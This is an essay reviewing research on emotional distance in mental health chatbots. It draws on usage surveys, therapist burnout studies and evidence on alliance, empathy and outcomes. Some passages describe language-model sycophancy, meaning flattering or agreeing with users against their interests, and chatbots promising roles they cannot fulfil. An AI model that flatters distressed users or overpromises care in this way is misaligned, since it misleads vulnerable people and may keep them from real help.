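# Emotional Distance as a Safety Feature in AI Mental Health Support

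## What does emotional distance mean when the helper is a machine?

Emotional distance in a mental health chatbot is the degree to which it avoids emotional closeness with the user. A more distant chatbot claims fewer feelings, uses less intimate language, expresses less commitment to the user, and keeps a more neutral tone. Some designers and regulators regard this restraint as a safety feature because they worry that people in distress will rely too much on a machine that appears to care for them. Others worry that a person who has just confided something painful may take a neutral reply as a dismissal.

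Programs have imitated therapists since 1966, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA. Current ones mostly run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to generate new text. These programs can converse fluently about almost any trouble at any hour, and many people now use them for that.

### Who uses chatbots for support, and which ones

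*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. This use was more common among younger adults, at 20% for ages 18 to 29, 13% for ages 30 to 49, and 4% and 2% in the two older groups, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, a Pew Research Center chart from the same survey.

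According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed as of November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot for help, 63% had told nobody.

British figures look higher, partly because the questions are broader. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together. A third had used AI for at least one of these in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Use also rises with distress. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, 29.3% of 584 adults who already used generative AI went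 to it for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress.

Many of these people have no therapist to compare the machine with. In a survey commissioned by the British charity Mind, 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the previous year had done so instead of using formal support such as talking therapy (*Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI*, 2026). Of that group, 31% preferred the chatbot and 18% could not get formal support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for support at least once a week. Interviewees mentioned losing insurance, spending months on waiting lists, being unable to pay ("I can't pay the $200") and not wanting to wear out their friends.

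Three kinds of product serve these users, and emotional distance means something different in each.

Therapy apps, such as the early examples Woebot and Wysa, are designed to provide mental health support. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes the typical early research version as a short, guided exchange based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change related habits. The maker of such an app can choose the app's manner and test it with patients.

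Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users talk to a character, often one they have shaped themselves. People use these apps to cope with loneliness and distress, though the makers did not build them as treatment. Users come largely for closeness, so making a companion app emotionally distant would defeat much of its purpose.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle any task, so their default manner has to suit both a request for a spreadsheet formula and a confession. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of those who sought company or support from AI used a general assistant, and 5% used a product made for companionship. Few users seem to have initially chosen an assistant as a counsellor. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had started with work or study and drifted into personal matters, some without noticing.

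Companion apps may have more occasional users than that 5% suggests. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20% of 2,002 UK adults had tried one, and nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Chatbot use was also higher in the study's online panel than in the country as a whole: 93% had used one, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC.

### The case for distance

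The argument for distance begins with three harms and traces all of them to closeness.

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, and either becoming distressed when it is unavailable or using it in place of other support. A human confidant sleeps, gets tired and has troubles too, so people spread their needs over several people. A chatbot has no such limits. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) quotes a user who values it because "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". The argument is that if the chatbot is also affectionate, the user's easiest source of comfort becomes the only one.

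Seeking comfort is only the first step in relying on an AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes it from trusting the AI's personal advice and from "emotional deference", where the user lets the AI settle questions such as whether a worry about a partner is "overthinking". Seeking comfort from a chatbot is no more a disorder than ringing a friend. Letting it replace one's own judgement is more serious, and users seem more likely to do that when the machine sounds like a devoted friend.

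In therapy, collusion means going along with a belief, avoidance or habit that maintains the client's problem. Language models are known to have a similar weakness, which researchers call sycophancy. They tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is likely because developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on to use them for months. On this view, an intimate manner makes sycophancy worse, since contradicting users fits badly with professing loyalty to them.

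A boundary violation is a departure from the helper's role that harms or exploits the client. Therapists distinguish it from a boundary crossing, which may be harmless or even useful. A chatbot commits its own kind of violation when it accepts a role it cannot fill. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) wrote test conversations in which the user discloses more and more over six turns, leading to a single request such as "be my therapist" or "check in on me every day". If the chatbot agrees, no clinician is there to keep the promise, and the user may stop looking for one.

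Kim and colleagues at Microsoft call the general pattern "warmth-mediated harm", in which warm replies can lead to over-reliance, one-sided attachment and the loss of human help. If they are right, a designer can reduce several dangers with one measure, without working out which users are vulnerable. This is useful because a general assistant usually knows little about the person typing. The default manner also reaches most users, since three quarters of the regular users surveyed by Enock and Margetts never change the tone settings.

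All of this assumes that closeness causes the harm, but closeness might only accompany it. A lonely person may enjoy an affectionate chatbot and depend on it, but might depend just as much on a plain one. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that what looks like over-reliance among their interviewees may reflect a life in which other support has failed or never existed. Making the chatbot more distant would not supply the missing support.

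### The opposing worry

People in distress usually want someone to understand them before they want advice. Empathy means recognising what a person feels and showing that one understands it. With a chatbot, we can observe only the second part. Validation means also telling the person that the feeling makes sense in their situation, without endorsing every belief or plan that comes with it. Invalidation means ignoring, dismissing or correcting the feeling. A chatbot built to keep its distance may do this without any hostile words, by ignoring a user's stated fear and going straight to a list of options.

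A cold reply is often riskiest for people with the fewest alternatives. Someone who has told no one else about a problem takes a risk by typing the first sentence. If the reply is a stock referral, they may close the window and try nobody else. One interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot but could not help feeling judged by people. A cold reply removes the freedom from judgment that allowed such a person to speak.

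Some developers of chatbot tests have built this worry into their scoring. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, gives its lowest mark for boundaries to replies that foster dependence or miss a crisis, but also to a "cold bureaucratic refusal" such as "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional". Its top mark goes to a boundary "held warmly", which means that the chatbot declines the clinical role, offers crisis help when needed and avoids promising too much, all in ordinary human language. This scoring suggests that a chatbot can keep its limits without being cold.

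Taking closeness away from people who already have it is a separate danger. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, Samaritans asks the British regulator Ofcom to watch for dependency, unhealthy attachment, and the mental health effects of a company suddenly withdrawing a chatbot. Making a familiar chatbot much colder overnight might have similar effects.

### Nine choices under one name

Designers who ask for "more distance" can mean different things. The table splits distance into nine choices, each with a sentence that an emotionally close design might produce.

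| Design choice | Sample sentence from a close design | What a distant design does |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Oh, I'm so glad you told me this!" | Uses plain, even language |
| Naming the user's feeling | "That sounds lonely, and a bit frightening." | Goes straight to facts or next steps |
| Claiming feelings of its own | "It breaks my heart to read that." | Makes no claim to feel anything |
| Self-disclosure | "I used to have panic attacks too." | Offers no life story |
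| Promises of presence | "I am always here." | Promises nothing beyond the conversation |
| Agreement | "You're right, he never cared about you." | Withholds a verdict, or questions the claim |
| Memory | "Last week your sister wasn't speaking to you. Has she rung?" | Starts each conversation afresh |
| Starting contact | "You've been quiet since Thursday, so I'm checking in." | Waits for the user to write |
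| Ending conversations | "Don't go yet, tell me about the phone call." | Lets the user leave, or suggests a pause |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse, but the difference is important. "That sounds frightening" is about the user and may well be accurate, while "I'm frightened for you" implies that the machine has an inner life, which the user has no way to check. A designer could keep the first sentence and forbid the second.

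Some of these choices concern wording, and others concern what the product does. Memory, check-ins and the handling of goodbyes matter even when a chatbot writes impersonally, since an app that messages a lonely person every morning builds a routine. In spoken products, tone also includes pitch, pace and loudness, which a transcript does not record, so Kim and colleagues analysed the sound separately from the text.

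Researchers group these design choices together too. Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking" for model behaviour that encourages users to form a bond with the model: displays of personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Their experiment varied all of these together on one scale, from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and treated memory as a separate factor. Vecchione and colleagues have a different list, which includes human-like cues, validation by default, constant responsiveness and weak ways of ending a conversation. An experiment that changes several features at once can show that they matter as a group, but designers cannot use it to work out which one to remove.

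### Warmth is not agreement

Of the nine, agreement is the one people most often mistake for something else, namely warmth. Warmth here means language that leads a user to infer friendliness and good intent. It is a style, and a chatbot can use it whether or not it endorses what the user believes or plans to do.

Suppose a man with social anxiety writes that he will skip his friend's wedding because everyone there would stare at him. A warm reply might be, "Of course you shouldn't go. You need to look after yourself." This is collusion, because avoidance maintains his fear. A cold reply, such as "Not attending is a reasonable solution," can collude just as much. Its tone is as neutral as an advocate of distance could want, but it still supports his decision to stay home.

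The reply "Avoidance maintains anxiety. You should attend" disagrees with his plan to stay home. It is correct as general advice but doesn't address his dread. A warmer version might be: "A room full of people sounds hard when you expect them all to stare. I don't think staying home will make the next one easier, though. Could you go for the first hour?" That reply validates the fear and disputes the plan. Warmth doesn't by definition rule out disagreement, but experiments are needed to test whether training language models to be warm makes them less likely to disagree.

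### How to test a claim about distance

Studies in this field often measure success by symptoms and by the therapeutic alliance. Symptoms are usually scored with self-report questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression (0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21), where higher scores mean worse symptoms. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. Studies of human therapists also measure burnout, a work-related state of emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (treating clients as objects) and a reduced sense of accomplishment.

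A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group then improves more than another, by more than luck would explain, researchers can credit the treatment rather than the kind of person who chose it.

A waiting-list control group receives the treatment only after the study period ends. It shows how much people would have changed over time without the treatment, but it cannot separate the effect of the treatment's content from the effect of receiving any attention.

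Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* describes a trial that combined the two. Anat Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students to a 12-week AI programme, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. This design can show whether a chatbot helps, but testing distance also requires comparing two versions of the same chatbot that differ in emotional distance, ideally in only one of the nine choices at a time.

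## Why do human therapists keep a distance, and do their reasons apply to a machine?

Therapists were arguing about emotional distance decades before ELIZA. Some of their reasons for keeping it concern the client. Others concern the therapist, who has to see another distressed person in an hour and still have energy left after work. Reasons that concern the therapist may matter little for a chatbot, so the two kinds should be considered separately.

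### From Freud's surgeon to "detached concern"

In 1912 Sigmund Freud advised fellow psychoanalysts to take the surgeon as their model and put aside their feelings, even sympathy, during treatment. The analyst should act as a mirror, showing patients only what they themselves brought. Freud argued that this coldness protected the doctor's emotional life and allowed the doctor to give the patient the most help. The second reason depended on his theory that patients transfer feelings about parents and other important people onto the analyst. He thought these feelings are easier to recognise when the analyst has revealed little that could explain them. Later analysts called this stance neutrality. Freud did not always keep to it, and the notes on one famous case record that the patient arrived hungry and was given a meal.

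Medicine developed a milder version. The sociologist Renée Fox introduced the phrase "detached concern" in 1959, and in 1963 Fox and the psychiatrist Harold Lief described how medical students learn this attitude, starting in the dissecting room. Their ideal doctor is detached enough to judge soundly and stay calm, and concerned enough to give sensitive care. According to *Yesterday's Doctors*, a history of British medical education, Fox never meant detachment to outrank concern. By 1965, the *British Medical Journal* had noted complaints that training took detachment too far and made doctors callous. Later reformers used Fox's phrase as a symbol of dehumanised medicine.

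The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern made the best-known case against detachment in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). She argued that it can make a doctor's judgement worse, because emotions direct attention. A doctor who feels uneasy when a patient says "I'm fine" in a flat voice will ask another question. Patients also tell more to a doctor who seems affected by what they say. *Empathy in patient care* argues that a culture of detachment harms practitioners as well as patients.

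Medical students still disagree about empathy. Those interviewed for *Lost in translation* regarded it as fundamental but differed on whether the doctor has to feel anything. In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, a 2026 Swedish study, a third-year student calls switching off empathy "a type of coping strategy that you learn as a doctor".

Even client-centred therapy, with its emphasis on warmth, kept one kind of distance. Its founder, Carl Rogers, wanted therapists to sense the client's private world as if it were their own, but without losing the "as if". *Examining the relationship between burnout and empathy in healthcare professionals* (Wilkinson, Whittington and colleagues, 2017) discusses this definition of empathy. A therapist who is visibly moved by a client's divorce can still meet Rogers's condition, but one who starts reliving their own divorce does not. Therapists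 have to know whose feeling it is, and they can do that while being very warm.

### How common burnout is

Today, concern for the helper's emotional life is mostly discussed as burnout. The usual measure is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a 22-item questionnaire about the respondent's feelings towards their work. Nine items cover emotional exhaustion, five depersonalisation and eight personal accomplishment. Each set is scored separately, so a therapist can score as badly exhausted while still caring about clients and feeling competent.

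O'Connor, Muller Neff and Pitman (2018), in *Burnout in mental health professionals*, reviewed 62 studies from 33 countries and pooled those with comparable figures. They estimated that 40% of mental health workers had high emotional exhaustion, 22% had high depersonalisation and 19% had a low sense of accomplishment. They treated the 40% as the share with burnout, which is a broad definition because it counts exhaustion alone.

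The percentages also depend heavily on which threshold researchers use. The inventory's manual sets a lower threshold for mental health staff than for other health workers. In studies that used the lower one, 44% of staff counted as highly exhausted, compared with 21% in studies that used the higher one. For depersonalisation, the figures were 26% and 9%.

Newer surveys vary just as much. In *Depression, anxiety, and burnout among psychiatrists during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 40.6% of psychiatrists in Beijing had some burnout, but only 12.2% had moderate or severe burnout. *Strategies for Coping with Burnout among Palestinian Mental Health Practitioners throughout Wartimes* reports emotional exhaustion in 24.7% of practitioners and depersonalisation in 11.9%. Those figures are lower than the pooled international ones, which is hard to believe of people working through a war. The gap probably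 has more to do with differences in questionnaires and thresholds than with how burned out the staff were.

In both the pooled estimates and the Palestinian survey, exhaustion is about twice as common as depersonalisation, so many exhausted therapists have not become cold towards their clients.

### Do the clients of burnt-out therapists do worse?

Two studies have linked therapists' burnout to what their patients reported. *Associations between therapists' occupational burnout and their patients' depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, Saxon and Barkham, 2018) surveyed 49 therapists in a public therapy service in northern England and matched their answers to the records of 2,223 patients. It used the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which scores exhaustion and disengagement separately, each from 1 to 4. Disengagement is a distancing from the work that resembles depersonalisation.

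Patients of more disengaged therapists improved less, by about 0.8 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.9 points on the GAD-7 for each extra point of disengagement. A typical patient improved by around five points. Most therapists' disengagement scores were within about half a point of the average, so the usual difference in improvement was under half a point on either questionnaire, which is small for any one patient. Differences between therapists accounted for only 5 to 6% of the variation in patients' results, though disengagement explained more than a quarter of that. Therapists' exhaustion did not predict results.

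The survey measured burnout only once, so the causation could run the other way. Therapists may well become discouraged when their patients keep failing to recover.

In *Clinician Burnout and Effectiveness of Guideline-Recommended Psychotherapies*, Sayer, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by measuring burnout first. They surveyed 165 therapists at the US Veterans Health Administration in 2019, then followed the 1,268 patients who began treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder with them over the next year. Of the patients whose therapist had reported burnout, 28.3% improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 36.8% of the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of improvement were 37% lower with a burnt-out therapist (95% confidence interval 15% to 52%).

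Sayer and colleagues then looked for an explanation in how therapists delivered the treatment. They coded notes from 6,844 sessions to see whether therapists had covered the required steps, and also checked dropout and the number of days between sessions. None of these differed with burnout. The burnt-out therapists seem to have followed the manual as closely as the others, which suggests that they were weaker at something the checklists missed, perhaps empathy or the ability to convey hope, though nobody measured either. Another possible explanation is that a badly run clinic could have both worn out its staff and slowed its patients' recovery.

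The two studies don't fully agree. In the English study, disengagement mattered but exhaustion didn't, while Sayer and colleagues used a single question that mainly measures exhaustion. Both studies are consistent with burnout doing some harm to clients, but only the English one suggests that emotional withdrawal is the harmful part, and it included just 49 therapists.

### Does empathy wear therapists out?

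People who defend professional distance usually assume that feeling for clients wears therapists out. On this view, a therapist who cares less stays in the job longer and so helps more clients.

The neuroscientist Tania Singer and the psychologist Olga Klimecki have challenged this by separating two responses to suffering. In Singer (2025), *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, empathy means sharing another person's feeling while knowing that the feeling is the other person's. If that distinction blurs, the result is empathic distress, in which the observer takes on the suffering as their own burden and wants to get away. Compassion means feeling *for* someone, with concern and a wish to help, but without taking on the same emotion. Singer and Klimecki hold that empathic distress, not compassion, exhausts people, so "compassion fatigue" is a misnomer.

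Their main experimental support is a training study. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 healthy women took a one-day course in empathy and later one in compassion, practicing at home after each, while 28 others trained their memory. After the empathy course, the women felt worse when they watched videos of people suffering. After the compassion course, their positive feelings rose and, by Singer's account, their negative feelings returned to their starting level. Brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with sharing pain after the empathy course, and in different regions after the compassion course.

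This is suggestive, but the study was far removed from clinical work. The researchers did not assign the women at random, and everyone in the training group took the courses in the same order, so some of the recovery may have come from getting used to the task. How much the women practised made no difference to any result. None of them had a caseload, and they watched videos for an afternoon rather than listening to trauma for ten years.

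Surveys of working clinicians also give some evidence that empathy doesn't cause burnout. Wilkinson and colleagues found ten studies of doctors and nurses that had measured both. Eight reported that people with more empathy had less burnout, and one reported the opposite. The review left out therapists because their relationships with patients are longer and of a different kind.

*Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome* (Maximiano‐Barreto, Raminelli and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies with 11,971 nurses, which was enough data to examine the parts of empathy separately. It calculated their correlations with burnout, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

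| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with burnout |
|---|---|
| Empathy overall | −0.15 |
| Empathic concern (caring about the patient's welfare) | −0.10, not statistically significant |
| Personal distress (being upset oneself by the patient's suffering) | +0.30 |
| Perspective taking (understanding the patient's point of view) | −0.21 |
| Fantasy (imagining oneself in the other's situation) | +0.15 |

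Personal distress here is close to Singer's empathic distress, and empathic concern is close to compassion, so the results fit the theory's prediction. But the figures are modest. A correlation of 0.30, based on only six studies, means that personal distress and burnout share about 9% of their variation. Workload or bad management may matter far more.

Results from other professions are similar. *Understanding the Links between Inferring Mental States, Empathy, and Burnout* cites research on clinical social workers, whose job is closer to a therapist's. Personal distress predicted their exhaustion and depersonalisation, but empathic concern was unrelated to any part of burnout. Among 294 French family doctors in *To be or not to be empathic*, those who scored high on both perspective taking and empathic concern had about a third of the odds of burnout.

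One complication is that clinicians usually rate their own empathy. *Emergency units and COVID-19* compared nurses' ratings of their own empathy with their patients' ratings of it. Nurses who considered themselves empathic were less exhausted (a correlation of −0.32) and less depersonalised (−0.26). The patients' ratings showed almost no relationship with either (−0.05 and 0.01). A worn-out nurse may judge herself harshly on every questionnaire she fills in that day, which would produce a correlation even if her patients noticed no difference.

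*Sustainable Compassion Training* disputes the idea that carers should aim for concern without shared feeling. It argues that suppressing shared feeling makes carers less sensitive to what others are going through and can harm the carers too. On either view, indifference is not the remedy. To last in the job, a therapist needs to remember that the pain is the client's, as Rogers said, and can do that while caring a great deal.

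### Is depersonalisation a shield or a symptom?

Depersonalisation is the most extreme form of professional distance. *How does burnout relate to daily work-related rumination and well-being of psychotherapists* describes it as an attempt to establish distance from patients by becoming indifferent and cynical about them as individuals. Maslach counted it as part of burnout itself, which makes it a symptom, but others regard it as a way of coping with exhaustion.

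Suppose a therapist hears about child abuse all week, sleeps badly, and begins to think of the Thursday client as "the abuse case". This detachment is a symptom of strain, but it may also make Thursday's session bearable. It matters whether the detachment does help the therapist, and whom it harms.

A survey taken on one day can't show whether distance protects therapists from exhaustion. If exhausted therapists are also more depersonalised, distance may have failed to protect them, exhaustion may have made them distant, or they might have been worse off without the distance. Similarly, people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even though painkillers relieve pain. The survey could also understate any harm from empathy, because therapists worn out by it may have resigned or stopped being empathic before the questionnaire arrived.

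To find out, researchers would have to follow the same therapists for months and see whether exhaustion falls after they become more distant. Few have tried anything like this. Of the 62 studies O'Connor and colleagues reviewed, 57 were cross-sectional, meaning they measured each person only once. So were 28 of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis of nurses.

Even if depersonalisation does protect therapists, it may harm their clients, since disengagement was the part of burnout associated with weaker recovery in the English study. This should make designers cautious about copying depersonalisation. A chatbot that treats each user as an instance of a category adopts the least defensible part of professional distance and gets none of the relief that might excuse it in a person.

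### Which reasons carry over to a chatbot

The table sorts the main reasons by whom they protect.

| Reason for keeping a distance | Whom it protects | Does it apply to a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting through a full caseload | Therapist | No |
| Not taking on clients' distress | Therapist | Not as self-protection, but mirroring distress may still harm the user |
| Keeping a private life private | Therapist | No, since there is no such life to protect |
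| Judging the situation soundly | Client | Yes, though the threat comes from training rather than attachment |
| Leaving clients to reach their own conclusions | Client | Yes |
| Keeping the helper's role limited | Client | Yes, and probably more strongly |

Fatigue is the clearest example of a therapist's reason for distance that does not apply to a machine. A therapist is more tired with the sixth client of the day than with the first. A language model ordinarily begins each conversation with the same parameters, the learned numbers that determine its replies, regardless of what it processed an hour earlier. Whether such systems could have feelings is disputed, but they do not grow exhausted across a caseload as people do. A designer who makes a chatbot emotionally distant because "that is how professionals behave" may be copying a precaution against a problem the chatbot does not have.

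A user's distress can still affect a chatbot. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so an hour of despairing messages can influence what it writes next. If the chatbot starts to match the user's alarm ("This is terrifying, I don't know what to say"), it has lost something like Rogers's "as if", whether or not it feels anything. Therapists stay steady partly to protect themselves, but also because a frightened person usually needs a steady helper, and that second reason still applies when the helper is a chatbot.

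Sound judgement was central for Lief and Fox. A therapist who has grown fond of a client may put off asking a painful question, or avoid saying that the client's drinking has got worse. Analysts call the therapist's own emotional reactions to a client countertransference, and *Causes and consequences of burnout among mental health professionals*, a review of 44 studies, lists them among the influences on burnout. Sycophancy can lead a chatbot to avoid painful subjects in the same way, even if it isn't fond of the client. Making its language cooler would not undo the training that made it sycophantic. The client still needs a helper with independent judgement, but emotional distance won't necessarily supply it.

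Freud's argument that a therapist should act as a mirror applies partly to chatbots. Few chatbot designers want users to work through feelings about their parents by transferring them to software. But a client who knows what the therapist hopes for may start trying to fulfill that hope. A chatbot that says it will be "so proud" when a user leaves her husband puts pressure on a decision that belongs to her. This is a reason for chatbots to avoid expressing a personal stake in users' decisions or passing judgment on them, but not to avoid saying something like "You sound worn out by this."

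The limits of the role probably matter more for a machine than for a therapist. Professional codes and ordinary life both restrict therapists' relationships with their clients, whereas a chatbot has only the limits that someone designs.

A therapist who says "I was sad to hear that" may be telling the truth and may have good clinical reasons for saying it. A chatbot's user cannot check such a claim, so honesty gives designers a reason for restraint that is unrelated to fatigue and that human therapists do not have.

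### What a therapist's limits also supply

Human tiredness has useful side effects. Sessions end because the therapist has other clients and needs a break. The treatments in the veterans' study ran for 8 to 15 sessions of 60 or 90 minutes, once or twice a week. Between sessions, clients have to get through a bad evening or a difficult phone call without the therapist, and they come back with something to report. Treatment also ends, so both people have to ask whether it has worked.

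The same study is evidence against the idea that scarcity is good for clients. Every three extra days between sessions was associated with about 20% lower odds of meaningful improvement. The therapists' average gaps ranged from 3 to 21 days, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user consults a helper forty times a day. Still, if human limits help, it is probably less because the therapist is hard to reach than because the treatment has a purpose and an end. A designer could give a chatbot both without making its language colder.

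Human therapists also have supervision, in which they regularly discuss their cases with an experienced colleague, partly for their own wellbeing. O'Connor and colleagues cite three studies in which poor or missing supervision was associated with more burnout. In one study of 189 community mental health nurses, those who rated their supervision more highly had somewhat less exhaustion (a correlation of −0.15) and depersonalisation (−0.22).

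Supervision protects clients as well. A colleague who hears about the case may notice that the therapist has started going along with the client's avoidance, or is too involved to see that the treatment isn't working. Therapists often can't spot these problems alone, and the client may be content with how things are going.

A chatbot has no burnout for a supervisor to relieve, but supervision's second purpose still applies. Few users have anyone else looking in on the conversation, and most of the young Americans in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for help had told nobody. Clinicians could review samples of conversations, with users' consent, as supervisors review cases. The need is arguably greater than with human therapists, because a bad habit in a widely used chatbot can affect everyone who uses it that day, while the English therapists in the analysis had an average of 45 patients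 each.

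## Do patients do better with warmer therapists?

Patients who feel that their therapist understands them tend to improve more than those who don't. Researchers have found this many times, but they have mostly measured empathy or the therapeutic alliance rather than warmth itself. Both are modestly associated with recovery, and it is hard to tell how much of that association is causal.

### The size of the association

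The largest body of evidence concerns the therapeutic alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with around 30,000 adult patients. The questionnaires in these studies include statements such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on." The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). In 23 samples from internet-based therapy, it was 0.275. Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29.

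Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Here, 0.278 × 0.278 = 0.077, so the alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the differences in how patients fared. The other 92% reflects everything else, including the illness, the treatment, luck and measurement error. If alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, a patient with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average result, compared with 41% for a patient with a below-average alliance.

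In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) found a nearly identical figure for empathy, a correlation of 0.28 with outcome (0.23 to 0.33) across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. In an earlier version of the analysis, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31. Results varied considerably between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

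Positive regard, meaning that the therapist accepts and values the client as a person, is probably the usual measure closest to everyday warmth. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* reports that meta-analyses also reliably link it to better results.

These three pieces of evidence overlap. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that patients who perceive their therapist as empathic also tend to report a stronger alliance, so adding 8% for empathy to 8% for alliance would be a mistake.

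The association also seems weaker in young people, who are among the most frequent users of chatbots for support. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* reports a correlation of 0.18, and correlations in earlier meta-analyses of youth therapy ranged from 0.14 to 0.22.

### Feeling understood and hearing empathic phrases

A designer can make a chatbot produce more of what therapists call empathic reflections, though no designer can program an alliance directly. Empathic reflections are remarks intended to show the client that the therapist has understood, such as "It sounds as though you felt abandoned."

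In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of about 0.02, effectively zero, between how many empathic reflections therapists made and how well clients did. The result was similar for what the client said next, ratings after the session and symptoms after treatment. Deeper reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were slightly higher for reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12) and summaries of what the client had said (0.15), but neither was statistically significant.

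Most of the studies counted reflections without judging their quality, so good ones could easily cancel out bad ones. Elliott and colleagues describe two exchanges with a client they call Paula, and in both the therapist's response would be counted as an empathic reflection. In the first, Paula worries that she is becoming too aggressive now that she has begun to stand up for herself. The therapist sums up the balance she is trying to strike, and Paula agrees while the therapist is still talking. In the second, the therapist guesses wrongly at how Paula criticises herself. Paula goes silent, sighs, waits almost nine seconds and says no.

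Counting reflections could also hide a real benefit if therapists offer more of them to clients who are struggling. Still, the result for reflections contrasts sharply with the 0.28 for empathy. Clients seem to respond to whether the therapist has understood them, and the number of reflections is a poor measure of that.

The bond may not be the most important part of the alliance either. *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome*, a study of online therapy for 40 traumatised patients, scored the three parts separately. Patients' ratings of the bond correlated with improvement at −0.12 to 0.19, depending on the symptom. Ratings of agreement on goals and on tasks correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.09 to 0.29. With only 40 patients, differences of this size could easily be chance.

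Patients often describe empathy as a source of confidence. *'She believed in me'* draws on interviews with people treated for depression. One person who had online cognitive behavioural therapy recalls that the practitioner "knew how I was feeling", which made it easier to try to change the feeling. Another was delighted when a family doctor praised the progress they had made on their own. These accounts suggest how empathy might help, even through a screen, though patients cannot know how they would have fared without it.

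### Which comes first, the alliance or the improvement?

A good alliance could be a result of recovery, because a patient who sleeps properly for the first time in months may well think better of the therapist. The patient's character is another possible explanation. Someone hopeful and easy to get on with might form a good alliance and recover quickly, whatever the therapist does.

Comparing patients with themselves over time can reduce both problems. In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) analysed data from the first seven sessions of 5,350 patients, drawn from 17 studies in nine countries. Patients usually rated the alliance at the end of a session and their symptoms at the start of the next. If a woman who normally rated the alliance five out of seven gave it six one week, the researchers could check whether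 she had fewer symptoms than usual for her at the start of the next session.

On average, patients who rated their alliance with the therapist more highly had fewer symptoms later. Patients who arrived with fewer symptoms than usual also rated the alliance more highly at the end of that session. Flückiger and colleagues describe this as an upward spiral, in which each improvement makes the other more likely. The link from alliance to later symptoms was stronger in patients whose alliance was good overall.

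This is better evidence than a single correlation, because an agreeable personality can't explain why the same person does better after some sessions than others. But it is still weaker evidence than an experiment. A therapist who introduces a useful exercise may get a higher rating that evening and reduce symptoms by the following week, without having been any warmer. Good news at home could also improve both scores.

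According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, a meta-analysis found that a therapist's average alliance across patients mattered more for results than differences in alliance among that therapist's own patients. This is evidence that likeable patients don't explain the whole link between alliance and results, since one likeable patient makes little difference to a therapist's average. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also treat "somewhat more successfully".

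### Who does the rating

How well empathy predicts outcome also depends on who rates it. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted success better than ratings by therapists or observers. Elliott and colleagues likewise found in their 2018 analysis that impressions of empathy predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, which check whether the therapist correctly identified what the patient thinks or feels.

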